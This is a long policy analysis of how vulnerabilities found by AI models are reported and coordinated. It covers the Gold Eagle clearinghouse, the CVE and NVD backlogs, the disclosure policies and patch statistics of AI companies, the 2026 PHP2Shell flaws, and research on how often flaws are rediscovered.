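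The order gave the clearinghouse three jobs: to "deconflict" scanning (keep several finders from searching the same code), to discover and validate vulnerabilities, and to set priorities for repairing them and distributing the patches. *Policy Pulse* objected that the order included no process for getting an AI model's findings to the people who had to fix the flaws. A separate part of the order lets the government ask for up to 30 days' access to powerful models before their release, but that gives information to officials rather than to maintainers.

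The White House announced the launch of Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, the White House said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities from many industries.

The order had called for an organisation that would look for flaws and help distribute patches, but CISA's fact sheet of 14 August describes only "a software capability" for taking in, validating and deduplicating reports of flaws found with AI. The other functions may still be added, but a company deciding today whether to contribute should judge Gold Eagle on the tool the fact sheet describes. CISA also said Gold Eagle would supplement private efforts, not replace them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

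Anyone can submit a report through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research organisation, operates both VINCE and CERT/CC. The law firm Steptoe (2026) explains that finders may stay anonymous or leave their details if they want to join the discussion with vendors.

Automated tools, including AI, then analyse the reports and rank them for CERT/CC. Paul Ruggiero of the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that this was for "potential coordinated vulnerability disclosure". CERT/CC can still decline a sound report, and it coordinates the ones it accepts as it did before Gold Eagle existed. Steptoe says that VINCE publishes reported flaws and suggested remedies, presumably after this coordination ends.

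The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, CISA helps to run it, and the NSA's director has a consulting role, but the public descriptions don't make clear which of them can read an individual report before a fix exists. A company holding unfixed flaws has to consider that uncertainty as well as the risk of theft from a central store. The legal protection for contributors is also unsettled.

In return, a company might learn that another finder has already reported the same bug, or get help from a coordinator that knows how to reach a dozen vendors at once. But Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, expects the greatest benefit to go to small operators such as local governments, which cannot find and assess new flaws on their own.

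There is little evidence of results. A month after the launch, most of what the public knew about Gold Eagle still came from the executive order, and Cybersecurity Dive judged its value unclear. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security and a veteran of vulnerability disclosure, wanted the government to record a baseline at once "or nobody will ever know if this helped". A useful measure would compare how quickly vendors fix flaws with and without the clearinghouse, not just count the reports that VINCE receives.

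### Does anyone need another clearinghouse?

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no clear reason to build a separate clearinghouse. He told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing a great job, and that Congress had given CISA the task of warning people about vulnerabilities before the Trump administration cut the agency's staff and froze many of its partnerships. He thinks the government should rehire people and rebuild those relationships. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, also saw no clear reason for a separate clearinghouse when the existing structures could have more resources.

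This objection is strong against a new organisation but weaker against the software. Gold Eagle sits inside VINCE and feeds CERT/CC, one of the existing structures Ringler would presumably want to strengthen. The Treasury's leadership is new, and critics liked that least. One reason for choosing the Treasury was that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Moussouris replied that coordination depends on trust, which researchers and vendors had spent decades building with CERT/CC and CISA, not the Treasury.

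Moussouris and Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, were more hopeful about particular jobs, though neither expected much from coordinated scanning. Moussouris said that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent", and that researchers outside it will go on scanning what they like. She thought it more realistic for government agencies to stop duplicating one another's scans.

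They differed on validation. Moussouris saw value in checking reports before they reached maintainers, while Lorenc thought the concern "probably a bit outdated", since organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. The value of checking probably depends on who is reporting. A frontier company with a strong model and human reviewers may send few false alarms. But VINCE is open to everyone, and participants in the CVE Program's forum complained of professional-looking reports that were wrong. Central checking would help most with reports from finders who hadn't checked their own work.

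Lorenc was more enthusiastic about the government telling people which flaws matter and what to do about them, which he called "a really important role". The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminals are attacking, so it could tell software developers what to patch first. It could also advise operators of industrial systems that can't be patched. An AI company knows much less about who is under attack, and this is the best reason for it to contribute findings that it could otherwise report directly.

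The most serious doubt is about staffing. Moussouris said that CERT/CC did not have the funding for enough analysts to run a programme of this size, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports might wait weeks or months for review. Even at one hour each, the 5,087 findings that Anthropic alone had reported by early November would occupy one analyst for about two and a half years. Automation might remove much of that work, but somebody would still have to negotiate with vendors who disagree or don't answer.

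Delay also matters more as deadlines shrink. Under Anthropic's policy for 2027, the details of a severe flaw could become public 30 days after the company reports it. If that report spent five weeks in the VINCE queue, the clearinghouse would start work after attackers could already have read about the flaw.

Moussouris advised accepting a limit far below "the list of all critical infrastructure software and key open source packages" and building capacity deliberately. Lorenc suggested a similar limit. He doubted anyone would treat Gold Eagle as the first place to report a vulnerability, but thought people would use it for flaws that needed national coordination. The bug in the image library might qualify if phones, browsers and hospital systems all contained it. A bug in an obscure program with one known maintainer would not qualify, and sending it there would only lengthen the queue.

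### ENISA's part in Europe

ENISA gives European organisations another way to get vulnerabilities onto the CVE list. The CVE Board oversees "Top-Level Roots", which manage groups of other Roots and CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). CISA and MITRE were the two Top-Level Roots when the CVE Program described this structure. ENISA is now a Root, which means it manages CNAs. On 1 July 2026 it appointed the Dutch company VulNow as a CNA, which *Policy Pulse* (2026) took as a sign that authority over CVE numbers was spreading beyond the United States.

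An AI company that distrusted the US government might prefer a European supervisor, but its records would still go into the same public list. Having more than one supervisor also requires more coordination. Daniel Larson of CISA told the July forum that AI tools are finding flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects, where it is often unclear who should assign the number. In such cases, several CNAs of last resort may have to agree on who is responsible and transfer records later.

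Johannes Clos, a disclosure expert at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told Infosecurity Magazine in April that he would welcome AI companies as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) and mentioned Anthropic as a candidate. He would also have liked companies to disclose what their bug-finding models could do before putting the models on the market.

The agency runs two other services. Its European vulnerability database, which opened in May 2025, gathers information about flaws that are already public, so it is not a place to report secret ones. Its Single Reporting Platform serves the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which since 11 September 2026 has required manufacturers to give early warning of actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. According to *Policy Pulse*, ENISA planned to launch the platform without a programming interface, so companies would have to fill in web forms by hand.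 That would work for a few emergencies but not for thousands of AI findings.

### Lightwell, Akrites and Athena

Industry groups launched several schemes in 2026 to coordinate work on vulnerabilities. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat started Lightwell. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, created Akrites, and Lorenc's company Chainguard created Athena. All three, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as industry-led, are for flaws in software. AI companies have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, for exchanging information about flaws in their models.

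These sponsors are closer to the code than the Treasury is. Red Hat builds commercial products from open-source components and has to trace flaws through them. The Linux Foundation's Christopher Robinson told the July forum that companies that depend on open-source software should contribute expertise, patches and tools, and suggested placing security specialists inside projects or foundations. The volunteers need this kind of help more than they need more reports of flaws, and a foundation is well placed to supply it.

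A private scheme also avoids handing unfixed flaws to a government. But its sponsor may have customers who would gain from early warning, and the scheme can choose whom to admit. Unless the three schemes compare reports, the volunteers could receive the same bug from several of them. Lorenc hopes that the schemes will work with one another and with Gold Eagle. He told Cybersecurity Dive that each vulnerability would come with a flowchart showing the finder whom to tell first and next. Nobody appears to have agreed on that flowchart yet, and until they do, a company could spend longer deciding where to send an ordinary bug than writing to the maintainer.

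### What happened when reports outgrew the National Vulnerability Database

The National Vulnerability Database is an example of a public programme that receives more than it can process. In 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Commerce published a report severely criticising how NIST, which is part of the department, manages the database. According to *Policy Pulse*, the backlog of records awaiting analysis had grown from about 13,000 to more than 27,000 and could reach 60,000 that year. NIST's severity scores matched those of independent assessors only 12% of the time. About 80% of records already had a score when they arrived.

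The 12% match rate is less alarming if a match means an identical score, because severity scales run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and two careful assessors can easily differ slightly. The other figures are harder to excuse, because NIST was spending scarce time scoring flaws that others had already scored while tens of thousands of records waited. The inspector general warned that public trust in the database would keep falling.

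Funding for the CVE list itself is less of a worry. In 2025 many people feared that the US government would stop paying for it, but in January 2026 it gained a protected budget line. The bottleneck has moved from naming flaws to analysing them. *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* (2026), on the blog flyingpenguin, noted that Anthropic announced Mythos only eight days before NIST decided in April that it would no longer enrich every record. The timing was unfortunate, but the announcement is very unlikely to have caused the decision, because NIST had been struggling with rising volumes for years.

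NIST had until 25 July to produce an action plan, and in August it asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for AI-driven research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). CISA has proposed changes to the CVE Program's governance, participation, data systems and record content to make its records more accurate.

A programme that wants more reports from AI companies should make the finder do most of the analysis. The CVE pilot already does this by requiring reproducible evidence, human validation and information about affected versions. A company that has the resources to search thousands of projects can presumably also describe what it finds, and a central office should not have to repeat the work.

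Somebody still has to check samples of that work, because finders may exaggerate. Erick Galinkin of the chipmaker NVIDIA told the CVE Program's forum that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, especially when a model produces a score directly. Models may do better when they judge each component of the score against defined criteria. A programme could require this method and compare a few of each company's scores with independent assessors' scores, which would take far less effort than scoring everything again.

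A backlog at Gold Eagle would also be more dangerous than the one at NIST. The records waiting at NIST describe public flaws, many of which already have patches, while the reports waiting in VINCE may describe flaws the vendor has never heard of. A company can avoid most of that danger by writing to the maintainer the same day it files its report.

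## What the companies report now, and how much of it is fixed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all first report a flaw in someone else's software privately to the vendor or maintainer. They differ on when the public learns about it and whether a government body or anyone else is told before then.

### Deadlines, and a policy without one

OpenAI introduced its disclosure policy in June 2025 in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), and its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) gives the terms as of September. The policy covers open-source and commercial software, including products OpenAI uses. A security engineer reviews every report before it goes out, even if an automated system found the flaw. OpenAI prefers to send reports to the vendor's security address or through GitHub's private reporting, and it usually publishes only with the recipient's consent.

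OpenAI doesn't commit to a publication date. It may publish without consent if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, if the vendor can't be reached, or if the vendor "has not acted with appropriate diligence". OpenAI judges whether these conditions hold, and it reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether. This flexibility helps maintainers who are making slow but honest progress. But if a vendor keeps asking for more time, its customers have no date by which they can expect to learn of the flaw.

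Under this policy, OpenAI may inform CISA and national response teams without the vendor's consent, in addition to the vendor or instead of it, but they are not preferred recipients. It may do so only "in certain circumstances", which the policy doesn't define, so OpenAI decides whether a public body learns of an unfixed flaw. The company also checks whether it uses the affected product and alerts its own teams if it does, so it may be able to protect itself before other users know there is a problem.

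Anthropic works to fixed deadlines. Besides the cut to 30 or 45 days, it is shortening the wait between a patch and the publication of full technical details from 45 days to 30. A body such as CERT/CC would be most likely to hear of a flaw when a maintainer has not answered Anthropic's report within 15 days.

When it announced these terms, Anthropic admitted that it had reported some high- and critical-severity flaws to maintainers more than 90 days earlier and still hadn't published them, although its own deadline had passed. It is giving those maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports on its dashboard, starting on 1 January 2027. It didn't explain the lapse or say how many flaws were involved. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) pointed out that those flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long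 as the new one. Project Zero's deadline worked partly because vendors believed that Google would keep to it, so a shorter deadline that Anthropic doesn't enforce may put less pressure on vendors than a longer one that it does.

The new deadlines will not apply to findings that no human has reviewed. This is reasonable because a model's report may be wrong, and publishing it automatically would embarrass a project's maintainers over a flaw that doesn't exist. But some unreviewed reports describe real and serious flaws, and Zorz noted that Anthropic had not said which deadline applies to them.

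Google tells the public early that it has reported a flaw. In the July 2025 post that described the upstream patch gap, Willis announced a trial in which Project Zero would publish the vendor or project, the product, the report date and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw. Google extended the trial to Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google DeepMind and Project Zero built to find vulnerabilities. A phone maker that uses the affected library can then prepare for an update or ask its supplier about one. Attackers can also learn from the notice which product to search, though Project Zero withholds the technical details.

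Anthropic's public ledger reveals much less. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full report that can't be turned back into it. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the details, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that they haven't changed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the ledger shows only the hash and a date until the maintainer has been notified, and then adds severity ratings and the discovery date. Users therefore can't tell whether a finding affects them. A clearinghouse couldn't use the hashes to spot duplicates either, because two finders would describe the same bug in different words and get unrelated hashes.

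Less is public about other developers. Since 2020, when it was called Facebook, Meta has had terms for flaws its staff find in other companies' products. Under these terms, a vendor has 21 days to respond and 90 days to fix the flaw. Neither xAI nor the leading Chinese developers appear to have published comparable terms or a count of their reports. They may report flaws privately, but outsiders can't judge how many they find or how long they wait before disclosing them.

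### From candidate to patch

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures of any frontier developer. They cover only open-source software, and readers can use them to follow findings from when a model first flags a possible flaw to when it is fixed. The May column in this table comes from an early version of Anthropic's dashboard, which VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* described, and the November column from Anthropic's latest update.

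| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12% of those reported) |
| Given a CVE number or GitHub advisory | 88 of the 97 patched | 733 identifiers across all findings |

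The share of reported flaws with a patch roughly doubled in just over five months. But Anthropic was reporting flaws much faster than maintainers could deal with them, so the number without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Many of the later reports were recent, but even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, more than 900 flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch 164 days later. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals.

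By November, the outside firms' work had led to 1,862 reports. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225, nearly two thirds of its total, straight to maintainers without the same independent check. Some of those may be false alarms, and the 94.2% success rate from the firms' checks does not cover them.

That leaves more than 4,000 findings that the firms confirmed but that aren't among the reports sent through them. Some are duplicates, or bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because attackers can't easily reach the code. But Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many other real bugs and not yet told the maintainers, because they lack the capacity to report them. The delay for these bugs comes before any volunteer sees a report. Anyone deciding which findings a public programme should receive has to consider these bugs, because nobody who could fix them knows they exist.

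The 94.2% also can't be applied to the roughly 31,600 candidates that the firms had not reviewed. Anthropic puts severe findings first, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. The rate measures how often a firm agreed that a bug was real, and firms can be wrong. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although that number lags behind the work.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare because they count different things. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes the first week of the firm's joint programme with OpenAI. Trail of Bits engineers found hundreds of bugs, submitted 64 pull requests (proposed changes to code) and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. A project may not accept a proposed change, and one issue may cover several bugs.

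OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* announced on 4 November that, in a later run, an automated system had validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and generated patches for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine gain full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or a little under $1,300 per flaw. The kernel's maintainers still had to approve the patches, so the 948 figure is comparable to Anthropic's count of confirmed findings, not to its 629 patches.

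### Why the published counts disagree

The most widely quoted figures for Project Glasswing are smaller than the dashboard's for the same day because they cover only high- and critical-severity bugs. According to *Policy Pulse*, Anthropic had reported 530 of these by 22 May, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. The dashboard, which counted flaws of every severity, showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches. *Policy Pulse* also mentioned 1,129 "additional unvetted disclosures", but adding these to the 530 gives 1,659, more than the dashboard's total. The two groups probably overlapped, or Anthropic counted them in different ways.

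Other reported totals are much larger. *Policy Pulse* reported that the Mythos model had found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, and Reuters later reported more than 100,000 for Glasswing as a whole. These totals presumably include flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own products, which a dashboard for open-source software would not show. Nobody has published how many of those flaws the partners have fixed, so neither total can be used to calculate a repair rate.

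Anthropic has also changed what it counts. In May, it counted identifiers only for patched flaws. By November, it was counting them for every finding, patched or not, which is how it could report more identifiers (733) than patches (629). The 733 consisted of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices that projects publish through GitHub, and a single flaw may have both. Fewer than 100 of the 230 CVE records appeared on the public list. The rest were for flaws whose disclosure windows were still open or whose records had not yet been published.

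Some corrections reduced the totals. In November Anthropic found that many of its reported findings duplicated others, so it stopped counting the duplicates. Its total of flaws reported to maintainers was therefore lower in November than in October, even though it had kept sending reports. Since one company can report the same bug twice without noticing, duplicate reports will probably be more common when several companies search the same code.

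The security firm VulnCheck found other gaps in June. Only 14 vulnerabilities in the ledger were listed with a CVE number, though VulnCheck wrote that all of them had been assigned one. In several cases the patch seemed to be older than Anthropic's report. The maintainers might have found the bug themselves, or someone else might have reported it first, as happened when AISLE reported a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied the fix. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched only if the fix came after its report, but a later fix may not have been a response to that report.

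The patch count may also miss some fixes, because maintainers sometimes release them without an advisory and Anthropic may not learn of them. A low count therefore reflects both slow patching and unrecorded fixes, and readers cannot separate the two using the dashboard.

### Why repairs lag behind

Every serious report needs a person to reproduce the bug and decide how much it matters. Anthropic pays six firms to do this before it reports a finding, but says human review is still the step that limits its pace. The maintainer then has to check the report again. Daubois (2026) explained in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the PHP team gives no verdict until a member has read the report and tried to reproduce the problem. The team is made up of volunteers and developers paid by the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that funds work on the language.

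Bad reports take up much of this time. Between 1 July and late October, the PHP team published 15 CVE records and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team group and validate reports, but people make every decision and work on every patch, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

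Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of its 5,087 reports, about 71%. A response may only acknowledge that a report has arrived, and far fewer reports have been patched than answered, which suggests that many maintainers have read the reports but have not finished the repairs.

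Anthropic now agrees on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. This protects the volunteer maintainers, but it leaves flaws unreported for longer, and only Anthropic and its reviewers know about them in the meantime. Anthropic also includes guidance with every report, and a patch or temporary protection where it can. The patches can save maintainers some work, but they still have to check that a change doesn't break anything that depends on their code.

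According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the company's programme also supplies security engineers, who review the models' findings before they reach maintainers and help write the patches. This is the most direct remedy tried so far for the shortage of skilled labour, but it takes a lot of engineers' time. Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers for the first week, and it would be hard to do the same for each of the 680 projects that Anthropic has written to.

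Other maintainers have asked for more reports. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reported that some wanted everything Claude had found in their software, including unreviewed findings, and that Anthropic created OSS Scanner in response. Projects get free periodic scans, but only if their maintainers opt in, as Kovacs (2026) emphasised in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. Each report contains a demonstration of the flaw, an explanation and suggested patches. The reports arrive sooner because nobody checks them first, so they may contain mistakes.

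These requests differ partly because some projects can handle more reports than others. A well-staffed project can run a demonstration and discard a false alarm in minutes, and its maintainers would rather know about a real flaw today than in two months. The two volunteers who maintain the image library can't check reports that quickly, and fifty unreviewed ones would stop them from fixing anything. OSS Scanner lets each project decide for itself, but the weakest projects are the least likely to sign up, and their users may need help the most.

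### The PHP flaws of autumn 2026

In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external security audit in years, with funding from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. While fixing a problem Quarkslab had reported, a PHP developer noticed signs of another in the way PHP handles running out of memory. An attack seemed possible in theory, but nobody could find a way to carry one out.

The security team then worked on several competing fixes. One might have broken existing websites, another might have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and a third would have required changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stopped and restarted over many months. The PHP Foundation later called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the decision process and a lack of resources.

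The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of OpenAI's programme, and 12 days later it reported that an attacker could use the memory problem to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, and the cloud security firm Wiz reported a further line of attack on 24 August. The PHP Foundation describes OpenAI's report as independent. However, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Wiz's discovery is probably better evidence than OpenAI's that others could have found the flaw.

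The bug arose when a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, which could make PHP leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. On a common type of web server with default settings, an attacker could use this to run commands without logging in. A second flaw could leave PHP pointing to memory that had belonged to an earlier request. Both were in code that nearly every request uses, which made them dangerous and hard to fix without breaking something else. The pair became known as PHP2Shell. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade and that PHP runs on about 70% of websites.

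From 11 August the repair was the top priority for everyone working on security at the PHP Foundation, and they eventually worked around the clock and through weekends. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a second post published on 21 October, described a coalition that the company had led for two months. PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release, while Wiz, Cloudflare (an internet services company) and others helped prepare protections in advance.

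The fix took 71 days from Calif's report. Under a strict 30-day deadline, the flaw would have become public on 10 September, before a patch was ready, leaving much of the web exposed. Anthropic might well have negotiated an exception for software this hard to repair. But the flaw had been unresolved since 2024, when no outside finder was pressing for a fix. PHP's maintainers seem to have needed a proven attack and enough paid staff more than a deadline of a particular length.

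The embargo failed at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release, when people began sharing the two CVE numbers online. The numbers contained no technical details, but attackers could tell from them that something important was about to happen. OpenAI has warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard, the company behind the Athena scheme, of breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*).

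The PHP team brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC the next day. Redmond's *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (2026) reported that the team advised all users to get ready to upgrade and warned that it might release even earlier if details became public. Both flaws had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. The updates came out at 13:40. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reported that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, had prepared installable packages.

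Attackers seem to have started before any of this. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts took place on 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers began to circulate, so the leak on 20 October can't explain them. Details may have escaped earlier, or the attackers may have found the flaw on their own. Mass activity began shortly after the release, when anyone could study the patch.

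*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. A week later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government. But the expected wave of attacks on ordinary websites had not come by late October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, and Whittaker concluded on 30 October that the world had largely avoided mass hacks.

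By December people were asking whether the alarm had been justified. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether it had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The small number of known victims is consistent with either. The alarm may have limited the harm by prompting administrators to patch quickly and take vulnerable sites offline. Reliable attacks may also have been harder to build than people feared.

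Two days after the emergency release, somebody published another flaw that could let attackers run code on PHP servers, and the maintainers were still preparing the fix on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Users had been exposed to a public, unpatched flaw for almost four weeks. Later that month, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described how an attacker could run code by exploiting an interrupted attempt to overwrite a user's session data.

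### What public bodies did for PHP, and what they could have done

A publicly funded audit in 2024 led to the first signs of the memory problem. The CVE Program assigned numbers to the two flaws. On the day of the release, CISA told organisations to patch immediately, and later set a deadline for federal agencies. ENISA took part in a joint statement.

Before the public knew about the flaws, OpenAI and its partners also informed CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force and authorities in other countries. The list that Zorz reported did not include Gold Eagle, which CISA helps to run. For the year's most prominent AI-found flaw, OpenAI therefore assembled its own group of responders and brought in public bodies as participants.

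OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage process based on this experience. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the bug and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it. Selected organisations then get early notice so that they can adapt the patch or block attacks. Governments are told next, then a wider group of distributors and operators. After the release, everyone involved helps users install the update. Whether an organisation gets early notice depends on its protective role, how much time it needs and how well it can keep a secret, and the maintainers have the final say.

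A clearinghouse would have added little to the exchange of reports in August, because Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all wrote to the same PHP team, which could see that their findings had a common cause. A clearinghouse might have been more useful during the embargo. As a neutral coordinator, it could have kept one record of who had received which details and on what terms, which might have helped settle the dispute with Chainguard. But it would also have been one more party that could leak the details.

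An outside body could have helped most in 2024 and 2025, when the PHP team couldn't choose between imperfect fixes. It might have paid for more developers or helped coordinate the changes to third-party extensions. CERT/CC probably wouldn't have taken the case, because nobody had yet demonstrated an attack and it often declines reports that lack strong evidence. A company's model could have supplied that evidence, but somebody who understood the core of PHP would still have had to write the fix.

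## The argument for pooling findings, premise by premise

A company that finds a flaw in the volunteers' image library can write to the two maintainers and tell nobody else. This private report is the real alternative to pooled disclosure, which means sending the finding to a shared programme that compares, ranks and passes on reports from many finders. The big AI companies already send private reports, so an argument for pooling has to show that it achieves something a private email doesn't. It can be set out like this:

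1. People other than the finder depend on the flawed thing.
2. Somebody else will probably find the flaw soon.
3. A shared programme lets people protect themselves in ways that a private report to one maintainer does not.
4. This gain is greater than the help that sharing gives attackers.
5. The finder can share at a tolerable cost.

Therefore, the finder should share the flaw with the programme.

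The argument also assumes that a company ought to prevent serious harm to others when it can do so with little sacrifice. Most of the disagreement is about the facts. The answer may differ between a clearinghouse and the CVE list, because only the clearinghouse is meant for flaws that are still secret.

### Who depends on the flawed thing

Others clearly depend on popular open-source code. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a scan of three projects, one of which is downloaded more than 350 million times a month. Automated systems probably account for many of those downloads, but a flaw in such a package would still affect a great many people who have never heard of it.

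The fact that people depend on a piece of software justifies only telling its maintainer about a flaw. If the maintainer can fix the flaw and every copy updates itself, users don't have to do anything. Pooling findings becomes useful when other people have to act and the maintainer can't reach them. For example, the volunteers who maintain a library may not know that a hospital uses it, and the hospital may not know either.

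A bug on a company's own servers is different, because customers depend on the servers but can't repair them. Flaws in AI models fall somewhere in between. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that people use a model such as Claude through its maker's website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Those companies might want to restrict what their products can do until the model's maker has reduced the flaw.

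### How likely is rediscovery?

A slow private report does no harm if nobody else ever finds the flaw. In 2017, before AI models were any good at finding bugs, two teams tried to measure the chance that someone else would find the same flaw.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied 207 exploits from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016. They used the group as a stand-in for a government's hacking unit. They divided the 14 years into equal intervals. At the end of each interval, they counted how many of the group's secret flaws somebody else had found and made public, then removed those flaws before the next interval. The median share found and made public was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals.

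*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often two different parties reported the same flaw, using bug records from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had a second finder. This rediscovery rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

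| Flaws studied | Found again within a month | Within three months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private exploits | no figure | 0.87% | 5.7% |
| Chrome | 6.9% | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android | 13.9% | 20.2% | 21.9% |

The two studies differ so much partly because they looked at different flaws. RAND's group wanted flaws it could use in attacks for years, so it had reason to prefer ones that others would miss. Bug records contain whatever people report. An AI company that searches popular open-source projects probably finds a mixture closer to the bug records, though some flaws found this way had gone unnoticed for decades.

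Both studies probably undercount rediscoveries. RAND compared one secret collection with public knowledge, so a flaw that a hostile government also knew and kept secret would have counted as undiscovered. Ablon called the overlap between such groups "a big unknown". Herr and colleagues could only see rediscoveries before a patch came out, because people have little reason to report a bug after that. The records are also incomplete. For example, two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

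If a flaw has a constant chance *r* of being rediscovered in each period, the chance that it is rediscovered during an embargo of *t* periods is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. At 5.7% a year, the chance over 90 days is 1 − 0.943^(90/365), or about 1.4%. At an assumed 20% a month, it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Nobody has measured a rate of 20% a month, though Android's 13.9% in the first month was not far below it.

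When someone else found the same Chrome or Android bug, they usually did so within a month. Cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 would therefore have avoided fewer rediscoveries than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes the risk is constant.

A maintainer with one bug could reasonably ignore a 1.4% chance that someone else will find it within 90 days, but even that low rate matters to a company with thousands of findings. In November, 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported had no known patch. Other people would find about 64 of them in 90 days at a rate of 1.4%, and almost 2,200 at a rate of 49%.

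Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that the old rediscovery rates are too low. Anthropic wrote in November that it was "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", but it gave no figure. The company could probably give one, because maintainers presumably tell it when they already know about a bug it reports.

The PHP flaws are only weak evidence of rediscovery, because Calif and OpenAI had both used OpenAI's technology. Wiz's later report is stronger evidence, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often rediscovery happens.

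Maintainers have noticed the change too. In April, Jeremy Stanley wrote to oss-security, a mailing list for open-source security, about an "unending deluge" of reports from people using AI. Walton's reply in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) quotes the message. Stanley worried that AI companies train their models on users' prompts, so a model might learn about a secret flaw from one user and help another to find it. Stanley was also tempted to assume that any flaw found with AI is "trivially discoverable by others" and to stop keeping such flaws secret.

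The worry about training data depends on how each AI company handles prompts, and Stanley didn't know how long the effect would take. The other, simpler reason for concern is that if one person can find a bug by using a public model to examine some code, others can too.

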